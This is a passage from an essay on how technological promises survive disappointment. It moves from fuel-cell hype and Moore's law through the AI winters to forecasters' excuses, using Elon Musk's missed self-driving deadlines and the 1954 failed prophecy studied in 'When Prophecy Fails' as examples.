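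Joly allows that repeated failures of specific projects can erode a general promise. His example is gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. Its early failures led social scientists and the American drug regulator to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Brown and Michael likewise note that failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged the reputations of professions and industries. AI has also had funding crises. But a promise that has lost credibility can still turn out to be right. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012 and American regulators approved theirs in 2017, years after these doubts.

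### Fuel cells after the excitement

The best evidence on which expectations survive a disappointment comes from studies of fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen or natural gas without burning it. In their full 2010 study, Ruef and Markard counted articles about "stationary" fuel cells, which supply buildings, in national German-language newspapers from 1994 to 2004 and analysed what the articles led readers to expect. *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments* (Konrad and Ruef, 2007) reports on a related project that covered 1993 to 2006 and also drew on professional magazines, investment reports, funding programmes and interviews with people in the industry.

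Newspapers wrote little about fuel cells in the early 1990s. Coverage rose sharply from 1997 and peaked in 2001, when the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* ran 120 articles on them. By comparison, it had run 170 on the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in 1997. Expectations also became more specific. Early articles praised the technology in general terms, but by the peak journalists were describing a "power station in the cellar" that would soon heat and light ordinary homes. Some manufacturers had planned to start selling these heaters in 2001 but didn't. The press did not blame them for this and kept reporting that success was close.

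From 2002 the coverage declined and its tone changed. In March 2003 Michel Brosset, a managing director of the heating company Vaillant, said fuel-cell heaters could compete only at around 1,000 euros per kilowatt, and admitted, "We don't yet know when we will reach this goal." Two months later the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* reported that they cost 20,000 to 50,000 euros per kilowatt of electrical output to make. The heaters lasted about two years, compared with twenty for ordinary ones. The article still quoted a prediction that fuel cells had a very promising future.

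| Level | What people expected around 2001 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Manufacturers would start selling home heaters in 2001 | Several missed the date |
| Type of technology | Fuel-cell heating would be competitive within a few years | People moved the date to 2010 or later |
| Society | Fuel cells would help supply clean and secure energy | It stayed largely intact |

Development work held up much better than press coverage. The number of fuel-cell conference days peaked in 2002, a year after newspaper coverage, then fell moderately and settled at a high level. Sulzer Hexis and Vaillant were the only companies developing fuel-cell heaters until several other European heating firms joined them around 2000. After 2002, German authorities set up so many new schemes that almost every federal state had its own hydrogen and fuel-cell programme. Sulzer Hexis closed in 2005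 and dismissed its staff, but by 2007 a successor company, Hexis, was testing a new model.

Konrad and Ruef give two reasons why the work continued. People lowered their expectations of the technology but still saw it as an answer to climate change and insecure energy supplies, and the years of excitement had left behind associations, research networks and public funding schemes. Ruef and Markard add the simpler reason that projects take a year or more to set up and then run for a fixed term. Some work may therefore have continued because its grants had not yet run out, rather than because people still had faith in the technology. This can't explain everything, because German states were still creating programmes after the peak, though officials may have planned the earliest of these before it.

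Hydrogen research is a useful comparison. Bakker and Budde report in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes* that after ten years of high expectations, hydrogen researchers struggled to raise money, especially from private investors, and blamed their own overpromising. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), on the same hydrogen and fuel-cell boom, found that the disappointment mostly affected places where people had not turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments.

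This suggests that the commitments did more than the vision to keep funding in place. Hydrogen and stationary fuel cells both offered clean energy, so both should have kept their funding if the vision alone had been enough. A general promise seems to survive best where people have already signed long contracts or founded institutes because of it.

Some specialists complained that continued confidence in fuel cells drew money and attention away from other, about equally efficient ways of producing heat and power together. Home fuel cells eventually reached the market, mainly in Japan and with subsidies, but they have not replaced the ordinary boiler.

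### Moore's law and the scaling of AI

An expectation is performative if it changes what people do and so affects whether it comes true. Joly cites the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 example of a bank that collapses because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The standard example in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year. He predicted ten more doublings by 1975, from about 60 components to 65,000. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

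Chipmakers then treated the forecast as a timetable. Equipment makers had to have new tools ready for the next doubling because they expected chipmakers to want them. Each chipmaker expected its rivals to stay on schedule even if it fell behind. Software companies could write programs for computers that nobody had built yet. From the 1990s, the industry published joint roadmaps listing the technical problems it had to solve by given years to keep up the pace. The promise-requirement cycle worked unusually well here because the requirements had numbers and dates, and engineers kept meeting them.

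Joly notes that calling such a trend a "law" makes it look inescapable, though people produce it. It is hard to say how much belief in the trend contributed. Smaller components were cheaper and faster, so companies had reason to shrink them anyway, and no roadmap could have helped if physics had not allowed it. Belief probably affected the pace more than the direction. In the 1960s, governments and airlines also expected supersonic passenger flight to become normal and spent heavily on it, but it never paid for itself.

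Published trends in AI have worked in a similar way, though only in part. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its developers use more computing power:

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. This relationship holds whether or not the people training the network believe in it. But the equation doesn't specify when anyone will pay for ten times the computing power. AI companies paid partly because they could estimate in advance what they would get for the money. Chipmakers, data-centre builders and electricity suppliers then had to commit years ahead, expecting AI companies to keep buying, much as the equipment makers had done under Moore's law.

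A forecast of how fast AI will improve each year depends on how much error falls as computing power increases and on how quickly developers add computing power. If investors lost confidence, developers would add it more slowly, but the relationship between computing power and error would stay the same.

Kaplan and colleagues also influenced other researchers with advice that was partly wrong. They recommended spending most additional computing power on larger models and much less on additional text, and several laboratories went on to build enormous models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of the company's largest, using about the same computing power but more than four times as much text. The smaller model performed better, and developers changed how they divided computing power between model size and text. The general promise of scaling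 survived for a good reason, because the experiment that refuted the specific recommendation was also evidence that scaling works.

A prediction can also fail because people believe it. If governments and companies slow AI development, as the AI Futures Project urges, its predictions may not come true by the dates it gave.

### Objections to the approach

One objection is that the sociology of expectations can explain any outcome. If a technology succeeds, a sociologist can say that promises mobilised the people who built it. If it disappoints, the sociologist can say that people restated the promise if the money continued, or that the promise collapsed if the money stopped. An account that fits all three outcomes equally well can't help predict which will happen. It would also have described the early years of membrane technology the same way if the membranes had never worked.

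Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) write in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that no theory yet explains why hype takes different shapes in different contexts. They compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. The hype patterns varied a lot, and how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels interacted. With only three cases, and such different ones, the comparison can suggest an explanation but not test it.

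The finding about institutions is a better reply because it can be tested. It implies that of two equally celebrated fields, the one with more long-term commitments when enthusiasm peaks will later lose projects at a lower rate. Researchers could measure those commitments before enthusiasm falls and then compare the losses. Equal rates would count against the explanation.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Researchers study fuel cells, gene therapy and nanotechnology because they were heavily hyped, which makes hype look essential to innovation. *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) gives a counterexample. In the 1980s industrial robots dominated public debate about automation, while programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, attracted far less attention and arguably had more effect. A fairer study would start from a list drawn up before the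 outcomes were known, such as every project that one agency funded in a given year, and would also follow the projects that got little publicity.

Critics can also complain that the approach does little to help anyone judge whether a promise is true. Brown and Michael deliberately keep that question separate, which is useful for studying how people respond to a claim but less useful for deciding whether to fund it. Knowing that the promise "machines will think" attracted money in 1960 doesn't help a funder judge whether machines will ever think.

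Pollock and Williams argue that with a radically new technology there is often nothing to check at first. Nobody has had time to collect results, the technology improves only as people use it, and it may not pay off until a great many do. If investors waited for proof, some technologies that would have worked would never be developed. Pollock and Williams therefore consider some exaggeration necessary, and think it should be judged more by whether it helps a promising technology come about than by whether it was accurate.

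One appealing defence of the AI pioneers draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of the "hiding hand". Hirschman argued in 1967 that people take on ambitious projects because they underestimate the difficulties, and then solve problems they would never have dared to face knowingly. On this view, the pioneers might not have started if they had known it would take seventy years. But Hirschman based his argument on eleven development projects. In 2016 Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein examined a much larger sample and found that this outcome was rare. More often, planners had underestimated the costs and also overestimated the benefits.

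Anyone who uses Pollock and Williams's test to tell useful hype from waste still has to judge whether the technology can work, because exaggeration is productive only if it can. The test was supposed to replace that judgment. Even when the technology does work, the benefits may go to different people from those who relied on the early promises. Joly describes a French dispute over maize genetically modified to produce an enzyme for treating cystic fibrosis. Critics accused opponents of genetically modified crops of denying treatment to children with the disease, but it later emerged that there were other ways to make the enzyme. Promises of this kind are riskier for a family waiting for one treatment than for an investor with a hundred projects.

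## When funders withdrew: the AI winters

Several times since 1960, governments and companies have stopped paying for AI research because they no longer expected enough from it. An AI winter is a period in which funding for and interest in AI fall sharply after disappointment. Most histories count two, one in the mid-1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Machine translation had its own earlier winter. At these points in the promise-requirement cycle, funders looked at the results and withdrew instead of accepting a new promise.

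### Machine translation and ALPAC

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the computer used a dictionary of 250 Russian words and six rules for choosing meanings and reordering words. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, told the scientists and government officials present that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He thought translating scientific literature in general might require as many as a hundred rules.

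Funding continued after 1959, the later of Dostert's dates. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation did not ask for an outside assessment until October 1963. John Pierce chaired their Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). He was the Bell Labs research director who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first distinguished between funding machine translation research because the science was interesting and funding it because it would soon save money or meet a need. Most of the funding had been for practical purposes, so ALPAC compared the machines with human translators.

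The Air Force's system cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including human correction, and took 109 days on average to deliver a document. A federal translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, produced better translations and guaranteed fifty pages in fifteen days. People reading uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than those reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. There was no shortage of translators, since the federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

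The committee put the government's spending at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure for American research was nearer $12 million or $13 million, because some of the money probably paid for computer equipment and for linguistics that had little to do with translation. The committee also argued that translation was too small a business to justify lavish research. This argument was weaker than the price comparison, because the government spent about $13 million a year on translation. A machine that halved that bill would have repaid even $20 million in about three years, though no machine could do so.

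Hutchins fairly criticizes one of the committee's comparisons. The committee printed samples from four systems, two of them still experimental, and remarked that the 1954 system's translations were more readable. But Dostert's team had built that system to handle only a small set of chosen sentences.

Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and that people long kept quiet about any interest in the subject. But the decline had started earlier. Projects at two universities stopped in 1962, Georgetown received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project stopped in 1964. Two others lasted into the 1970s. When Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects.

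Pierce had wanted research on language to continue. He recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. That was more than the $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work, according to ALPAC's figures.

Even some people who accepted the report's verdict still believed the general promise. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, agreed that the machines of the day were useless without human editors. In the same letter he said he was "convinced that we will some day reach the point" where automatic translation was feasible, though it was "anybody's guess" when. His prediction turned out to be right, but because he gave no date, nothing in the report could count against it.

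### Lighthill and the Edinburgh laboratory

Britain's Science Research Council asked a much looser question. McCarthy explains in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the council's head, Brian Flowers, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for a report to help it decide which AI research to support. The historian Thomas Haigh writes more bluntly in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

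In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed funding for work that tried to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. With ten choices at each step, a plan of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, and a plan of twenty steps has 10²⁰. Checking them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Programs that did well on toy problems could therefore be useless on real ones, and faster computers would help very little. The objection was sound for programs that search blindly, but it did not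 rule out methods that learn which choices to ignore.

Haigh, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, adds that researchers had left themselves open to this attack by presenting narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence. A critic who discredited that connection could make the achievements look pointless.

The council published the survey with four replies, one of them by Michie, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland et al., 1973). According to most accounts, British support for AI then collapsed. It is much less clear whether the report also caused cuts abroad, because American funding was changing for other reasons.

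The Pentagon's research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. It gave the money to laboratories it knew, without competitive review or asking for specific results. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities, barred the agency from funding work that was not directly related to military needs. American laboratories therefore faced stricter requirements from the year of Lighthill's report, regardless of whether the report influenced American officials.

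### Expert systems, Japan and Strategic Computing

Funding returned in the early 1980s, when AI researchers had a product to sell, the expert system. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules, which a programmer writes after interviewing the specialist. The best-known one, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into factory instructions. Haigh tells its story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. One founder recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear every week.

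In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project. The history website Brewminate describes it as a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that could draw logical inferences in natural language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded three AI companies, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. Britain and Europe responded with programmes of their own.

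The Japanese project had a checkable hardware target of 100 million to one billion logical inferences a second, and its last machines reached the lower end of that range. But they could not converse or reason as the publicity had suggested, and ordinary commercial computers had improved so much that few people wanted specialised ones. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* refers to the "quiet disappearance" of the project's original goals. Japan did not cancel the project, which ran for its full ten years.

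In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it promoted to Congress by promising direct military uses. The plan depended on existing methods for expert systems, vision and language working on a large scale once the hardware improved. The main test was a driverless military vehicle. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. According to a history of the programme that Haigh quotes, DARPA's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and moved the money to high-performance computing. However, vehicle research that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became an important foundation for later self-driving cars.

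The market for expert systems failed because companies bought them to save on experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which DEC could easily afford if its savings were anywhere near $40 million. Most customers had no such savings to offset the expense. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came out of universities and industrial laboratories at about the same time and also looked impractical at first. But companies made databases part of their everyday operations, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

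Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, had warned of much of this at a conference in 1984. In his worst case, set five years ahead, the driverless vehicles failed, the Japanese government got out of computing, every start-up collapsed, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 talk, says that all of it had happened by 1989. This slightly overstates the match, because the Japanese project still had three years to run. McDermott had also called the scenario unlikely, so he deserves more credit for describing the danger than for forecasting it.

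### Did checkable requirements end the funding?

Support for AI presumably broke down where a funder had a requirement with a date and a test. A laboratory can explain away a missed prediction more easily than it can explain to a paying customer why the vehicle does not drive.

| Case | Requirement | Judge | How the money ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Practical savings or better service, no fixed date | ALPAC, for three agencies | Agencies withdrew over several years |
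| British AI | No specific result | Lighthill, for the research council | Council cut its support |
| Fifth Generation | Inference speed within ten years | Japan's trade ministry | Project reached the end of its term |
| Strategic Computing | Military prototypes, with planned demonstrations | DARPA | DARPA dropped the vehicle and moved the money |
| Expert systems | Savings greater than costs | Each customer | Sales collapsed |

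Only Strategic Computing fits this pattern well, and budget cuts also played a part there. Machine translation had a test but no enforced deadline, since the agencies kept funding it for years after the date Dostert had predicted. The Lighthill case had neither a test nor an enforced deadline. The Fifth Generation project had both, but its fixed term seems to have protected it, because officials could let it expire without declaring it a failure.

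Meeting a requirement did not guarantee more money either. In 1971 ARPA gave researchers five years to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 per cent. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met these targets in 1976, though only for sentences that followed a restrictive grammar, and ARPA still ended the programme.

Machine translation and expert systems both had customers with a cheaper or easier alternative. The agencies could hire translators, and companies could go back to ordinary software and staff. DARPA, too, had another field of computing that it preferred to fund. This explanation doesn't cover Lighthill's report, which reads more like a dispute over what counted as a science. The explanation is also based on only these few cases, so it needs testing on others.

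The idea about requirements better explains why funding continued. Through the 1960s ARPA asked its favoured laboratories for no specific results, so when Simon's chess deadline passed in 1967, the agency had no contractual target to judge the failure against. Failed predictions did little harm to AI laboratories as long as their funder had not asked for specific results.

In each case the funders lost confidence in a method, a laboratory or a product. They didn't have to decide whether machines would ever think, and ALPAC even wanted researchers to "press forward undaunted" in the name of science.

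### How deep the winters were

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the AI winter of the 1970s never happened. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the main American society for computing. Membership about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. It grew about 23 per cent a year during the supposed winter, compared with about 19 per cent a year in the four years before it. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

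These figures do not measure funding. Joining a society costs little, and a field can attract students while its biggest laboratories lose contracts. Haigh accepts that DARPA's changes may have hurt those laboratories, but he suspects that people came to see the laboratories' bad years as the whole field's because their researchers gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, write that major funders reduced their investment from 1974 onwards. They add that for a decade many researchers avoided the term "AI" and preferred names like "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". This is hard to reconcile with the near-tripling in membership of a group that had "artificial intelligence" in its name. Many researchers had also worked under the label "pattern recognition" since the 1950s and did not consider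 themselves part of AI. Some people surely did choose a safer title for a grant application, but for the 1970s the evidence supports a narrower claim, that a few leading laboratories struggled while the field grew.

Haigh agrees that the second winter was real. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, he reports that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to a low in about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Even so, he found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers, and in South Korea funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

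### New names and new methods

Some of the work on expert systems survived the second winter under a different name. In the 1990s, software companies sold the basic idea, rule-based automation, as "business logic", which avoided the embarrassing old label. Some projects also continued. Doug Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules by hand, outlasted the industrial consortium that had paid for it. A private company took it over in 1994, and it now contains about 30 million rules.

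The more important work used different methods. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek began to build speech recognition on statistics. They measured how often one word followed another in a very large body of text, instead of writing rules of grammar. Much of the text came from legal documents that IBM had typed up while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. In the late 1980s they applied the same approach to translation, with equally good results, but IBM did not regard either project as artificial intelligence.

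Dostert's promise therefore came true by a method he had not imagined. He had expected to need perhaps a hundred rules, but the IBM group succeeded by abandoning handwritten rules. In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins dates the field's general revival to the 1980s, when newer rule-based systems also came into use.

Neural networks had a similar history. The leading AI textbooks of the early 1980s omitted or dismissed them, so researchers did much of their work in psychology and engineering departments. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers by working backwards from each error and adjusting every connection according to how much it contributed. Ten years later banks were using such networks to read handwritten numbers on cheques. Hinton, one of the people who revived the field, had trained in AI in the 1970s at Edinburgh,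 the university at the centre of Lighthill's attack.

This success drew researchers away from the original aim. They had learned to promise a better speech recogniser or cheque reader, and few talked about general intelligence. Brooks, the roboticist, complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems". The small group that took up the name "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s wanted to reverse that retreat. The new name had an advantage over the old one because funders did not yet associate it with disappointment. The group published a book under that title in 2007 and held the first conference on AGI in Memphis in 2008. Legg, who had suggested the name, co-founded DeepMind two years later, and the company pursued the same aim with money from investors.

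Most labels in computing are not revived once they fall out of favour. In his 2023 talk, Haigh treats AI as a brand and compares it with names such as "management information systems", which were supposed to give every manager all of a firm's information at once. Business computing replaced such names when they became stale or embarrassing. He finds the closest match to AI in the "cashless society", which was fashionable in the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2010s, perhaps because the phrase describes a future without specifying the technology. The term AI is similarly flexible, so when rules failed, the same name and promise could be applied to neural networks. Haigh also asks whether science fiction helped, since novels and films had made people familiar with thinking machines but not with management information systems.

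### Controversy and exaggeration

Ballatore and Natale have a different explanation. They call the thinking machine a technological myth, a widely shared set of beliefs that has practical effects whether or not it is true. On their account, the myth is a dialogue about the open question of whether anyone can build such a machine. Every failure gives critics something to say and believers something to answer, and the argument keeps the question in public view. They point out that popular science magazines printed enthusiasts and sceptics side by side even in the optimistic 1960s, so scepticism was present all along, which is easy to miss when the history is told as alternating summers and winters.

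They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, which controversy has also sustained for decades. Parapsychology shows that controversy can keep a field going without results. But they acknowledge that AI's results have been far more impressive, so it is hard to say how much controversy contributed to AI's survival. People may have kept believing in thinking machines simply because computers kept getting better and nobody had proved such machines impossible.

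The timing also fits poorly with Ballatore and Natale's theory. Public discussion of AI fell by more than two thirds between the 1980s and 2010, yet the idea survived as well as it had when discussion was widespread. Attention returned when neural networks began to beat other methods. Controversy probably helps an idea stay famous, but it is unlikely to have brought AI back. In 2023, Ballatore and Natale also expected that hopes of human-level AI would probably be disappointed again, a prediction that looks much less safe now.

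*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) draws on documents from the earlier booms and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly conducted from 2017 to 2019. Galanos also rejects the winter metaphor, because AI is a bundle of technologies, some of which kept developing when trust and funding were low, and because the word "winter" suggests that the pattern must repeat like the seasons. Galanos instead describes hype as moving from one social group to another, either because specialists rename their work or because people outside the field take it up. The spread of the Fifth Generation promise from Japanese officials to American professors and then to Congress fits this description well.

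The specialists could not agree on what AI was, and they worried that hype would lead people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Yet many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. A sample of 25 people in one country during a boom is too limited to show how common this is, though researchers have little reason to invent such an admission. It may explain why memories of past winters did not make the promises more modest. A researcher who exaggerates may win a grant this year, while any backlash comes later and falls on everyone in the field, including those who were careful.

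## What forecasters and their followers say when a date passes

When a promised machine hasn't appeared by the predicted year, the forecaster usually has to explain why. The psychologist Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and recorded how they explained the ones that failed. AI forecasters give much the same explanations, a few of which are fair.

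### Explanations that protect a forecast

Tetlock's study, published in 2005, covered 284 experts and more than 80,000 probability estimates. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that experts rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10. One question was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Numerical ratings left the experts little room to argue later about what they had meant.

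According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts commonly said that a failed forecast had been a near miss, but almost none of them made the same allowance for rivals. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry. Others said that only the timing was off, or that the conditions for the forecast had never arisen. Some misremembered their forecasts and so did not think they had been wrong, and one expert suggested that such forgetting usefully unclutters the mind.

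Tetlock measured how strongly experts agreed with each explanation, not how many excuses they made. Those who had been wrong agreed with the explanations more than those who had been right. The worst forecasters were the "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain most events with one big idea. They still did worse than the others after he adjusted their scores to allow for near misses and for erring on the safe side. Collins adds that forecasters who began the study confident in their ability sounded like radical sceptics about forecasting by the end.

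All four explanations appear in AI forecasting. Kurzweil used the near-miss defence when he graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted the "essentially" correct ones as successes. This defence is fair if someone can measure how close the prediction came, as is possible with the later figures for Amodei's forecast about code.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that his 2016 remark about radiologists had been too broad, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may well be right about the direction, but he had advised people to stop training radiologists, and the timing was what mattered to a medical student choosing a career in 2016.

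Minsky said the conditions had not been met. In 2001 he gave a talk on why nobody had built anything like HAL, the thinking computer in the film *2001*, on which he had advised. He blamed researchers for neglecting the problem of common sense and working on fashionable methods such as neural networks. His explanation now looks weak, because the systems that later acquired a good deal of common sense are neural networks.

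OpenAI offered a version of the "right mistake" defence in advance. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It said it was not sure the decision was right, but thought the field would eventually need rules about what to publish. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The defence is reasonable here because OpenAI had said only that misuse might happen. A small chance of serious harm can justify a precaution, but it doesn't justify telling people that the harm is likely.

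### Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has predicted self-driving cars almost every year since 2016, usually for the same year or the next. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches the road. Most of his forecasts are about when nobody will have to watch, which is called "unsupervised" driving.

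| When Musk said it | What he predicted | What had happened by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive |
| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none |
| July 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere without a person, complete in 2020 | Selected customers were testing software they had to supervise |
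| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than people in 2021 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| January 2022 | Safer than a human driver in 2022 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| July 2023 | Better than a human driver by the end of 2023 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California in 2025 | Tesla ran a small taxi service in Austin, with staff in the cars |
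| January 2026 | European and Chinese approval of the supervised software in February 2026 | Tesla was still waiting in December for China and for EU-wide approval |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027 | Deadline not reached |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving that works everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Deadline not reached |

On an ordinary reading, all eight forecasts whose deadlines have passed were wrong. If the forecasts were independent, a forecaster with an even chance of being right each time would have a 1 in 256 chance of missing all eight. These were not independent, because most depended on the same software, so one mistaken assumption could have spoiled several. But a forecaster who finds such a mistake should be less sure of the next date. In January 2022 Musk said he would be shocked to miss that year's target. In December 2026, as Ehsan (2026)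 reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, he was 99 per cent confident of the latest one. An outsider could have predicted most of his revisions from earlier ones, so he fails the test for honest revision.

Musk rarely denies that he missed a date. Early in 2018 he said Tesla could have made the coast-to-coast drive, but only with code written specially for the route, and he asked for another three to six months. In 2019 he told investors, "Sometimes I am not on time, but I get it done." In 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving), then predicted success by the end of the year. He sounds candid in these admissions, but he treats lateness as the only thing that could go wrong. He also never added several years to a new date, as his record of lateness gave him reason to do.

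At the shareholder meeting in December 2026 he gave a different kind of explanation, blaming a faulty component from an outside supplier, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. He said the fault left an older Tesla chip with one eighth of the newer chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data. Tesla had intended about a third. Roughly four million cars contain the older chip. Executives had skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading these cars at the October earnings call (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). The fault may be real, but it does not excuse the earlier forecasts, because Tesla had told buyers since 2016 that their cars already contained all the hardware they would need. Some buyers have since sued over that claim.

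Still, Tesla has delivered part of what Musk promised. In August, its Austin cars seemed to be running without staff on board (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In November, it carried passengers in eight cities in Texas and Florida (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). Two of those cities also have the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a driver still supervises each car because of California's rules.

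On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised miles. Tesla could have reached the total without them. Going from one million to ten million in thirteen weeks takes an average of about 700,000 miles a week, and Tesla had already reached 558,000 in its best week by late October.

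Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, is well ahead of Tesla. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week with no driver between April and June, about seven times Tesla's best week. Musk nevertheless wrote in October that the race "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart that covered only Austin and compared Tesla's 438,000 miles in its latest week with Waymo's spring average of 406,000. Waymo's success shows that Musk was right to think cars could drive themselves, but Waymo used more sensors and detailed maps, which he had dismissed as unnecessary.

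The forecast for 2027 is again loosely worded, because software could technically "work" everywhere on Earth and still be illegal in most places. In January 2026 Musk expected European and Chinese approval within weeks. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that in December he hoped to get both that month. He was more cautious about details. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he planned to sell only "a few" Cybercabs in December, because Tesla staff still have to move stuck cars remotely and the software that would let owners do so is unfinished. That unfinished software suggests Tesla was less than 99 per cent sure of having driverless cars everywhere within thirteen months.

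### The comparison with failed prophecy

Many observers compare people who keep believing in AI after missed dates to religious groups that survive a failed prophecy. The comparison usually draws on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens wrote messages through her hand. She expected a flood to devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers to rescue her followers the day before.

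No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity then telephoned the newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Followers who had given up jobs and possessions could not easily admit a mistake, and they would feel better if others came to share their belief.

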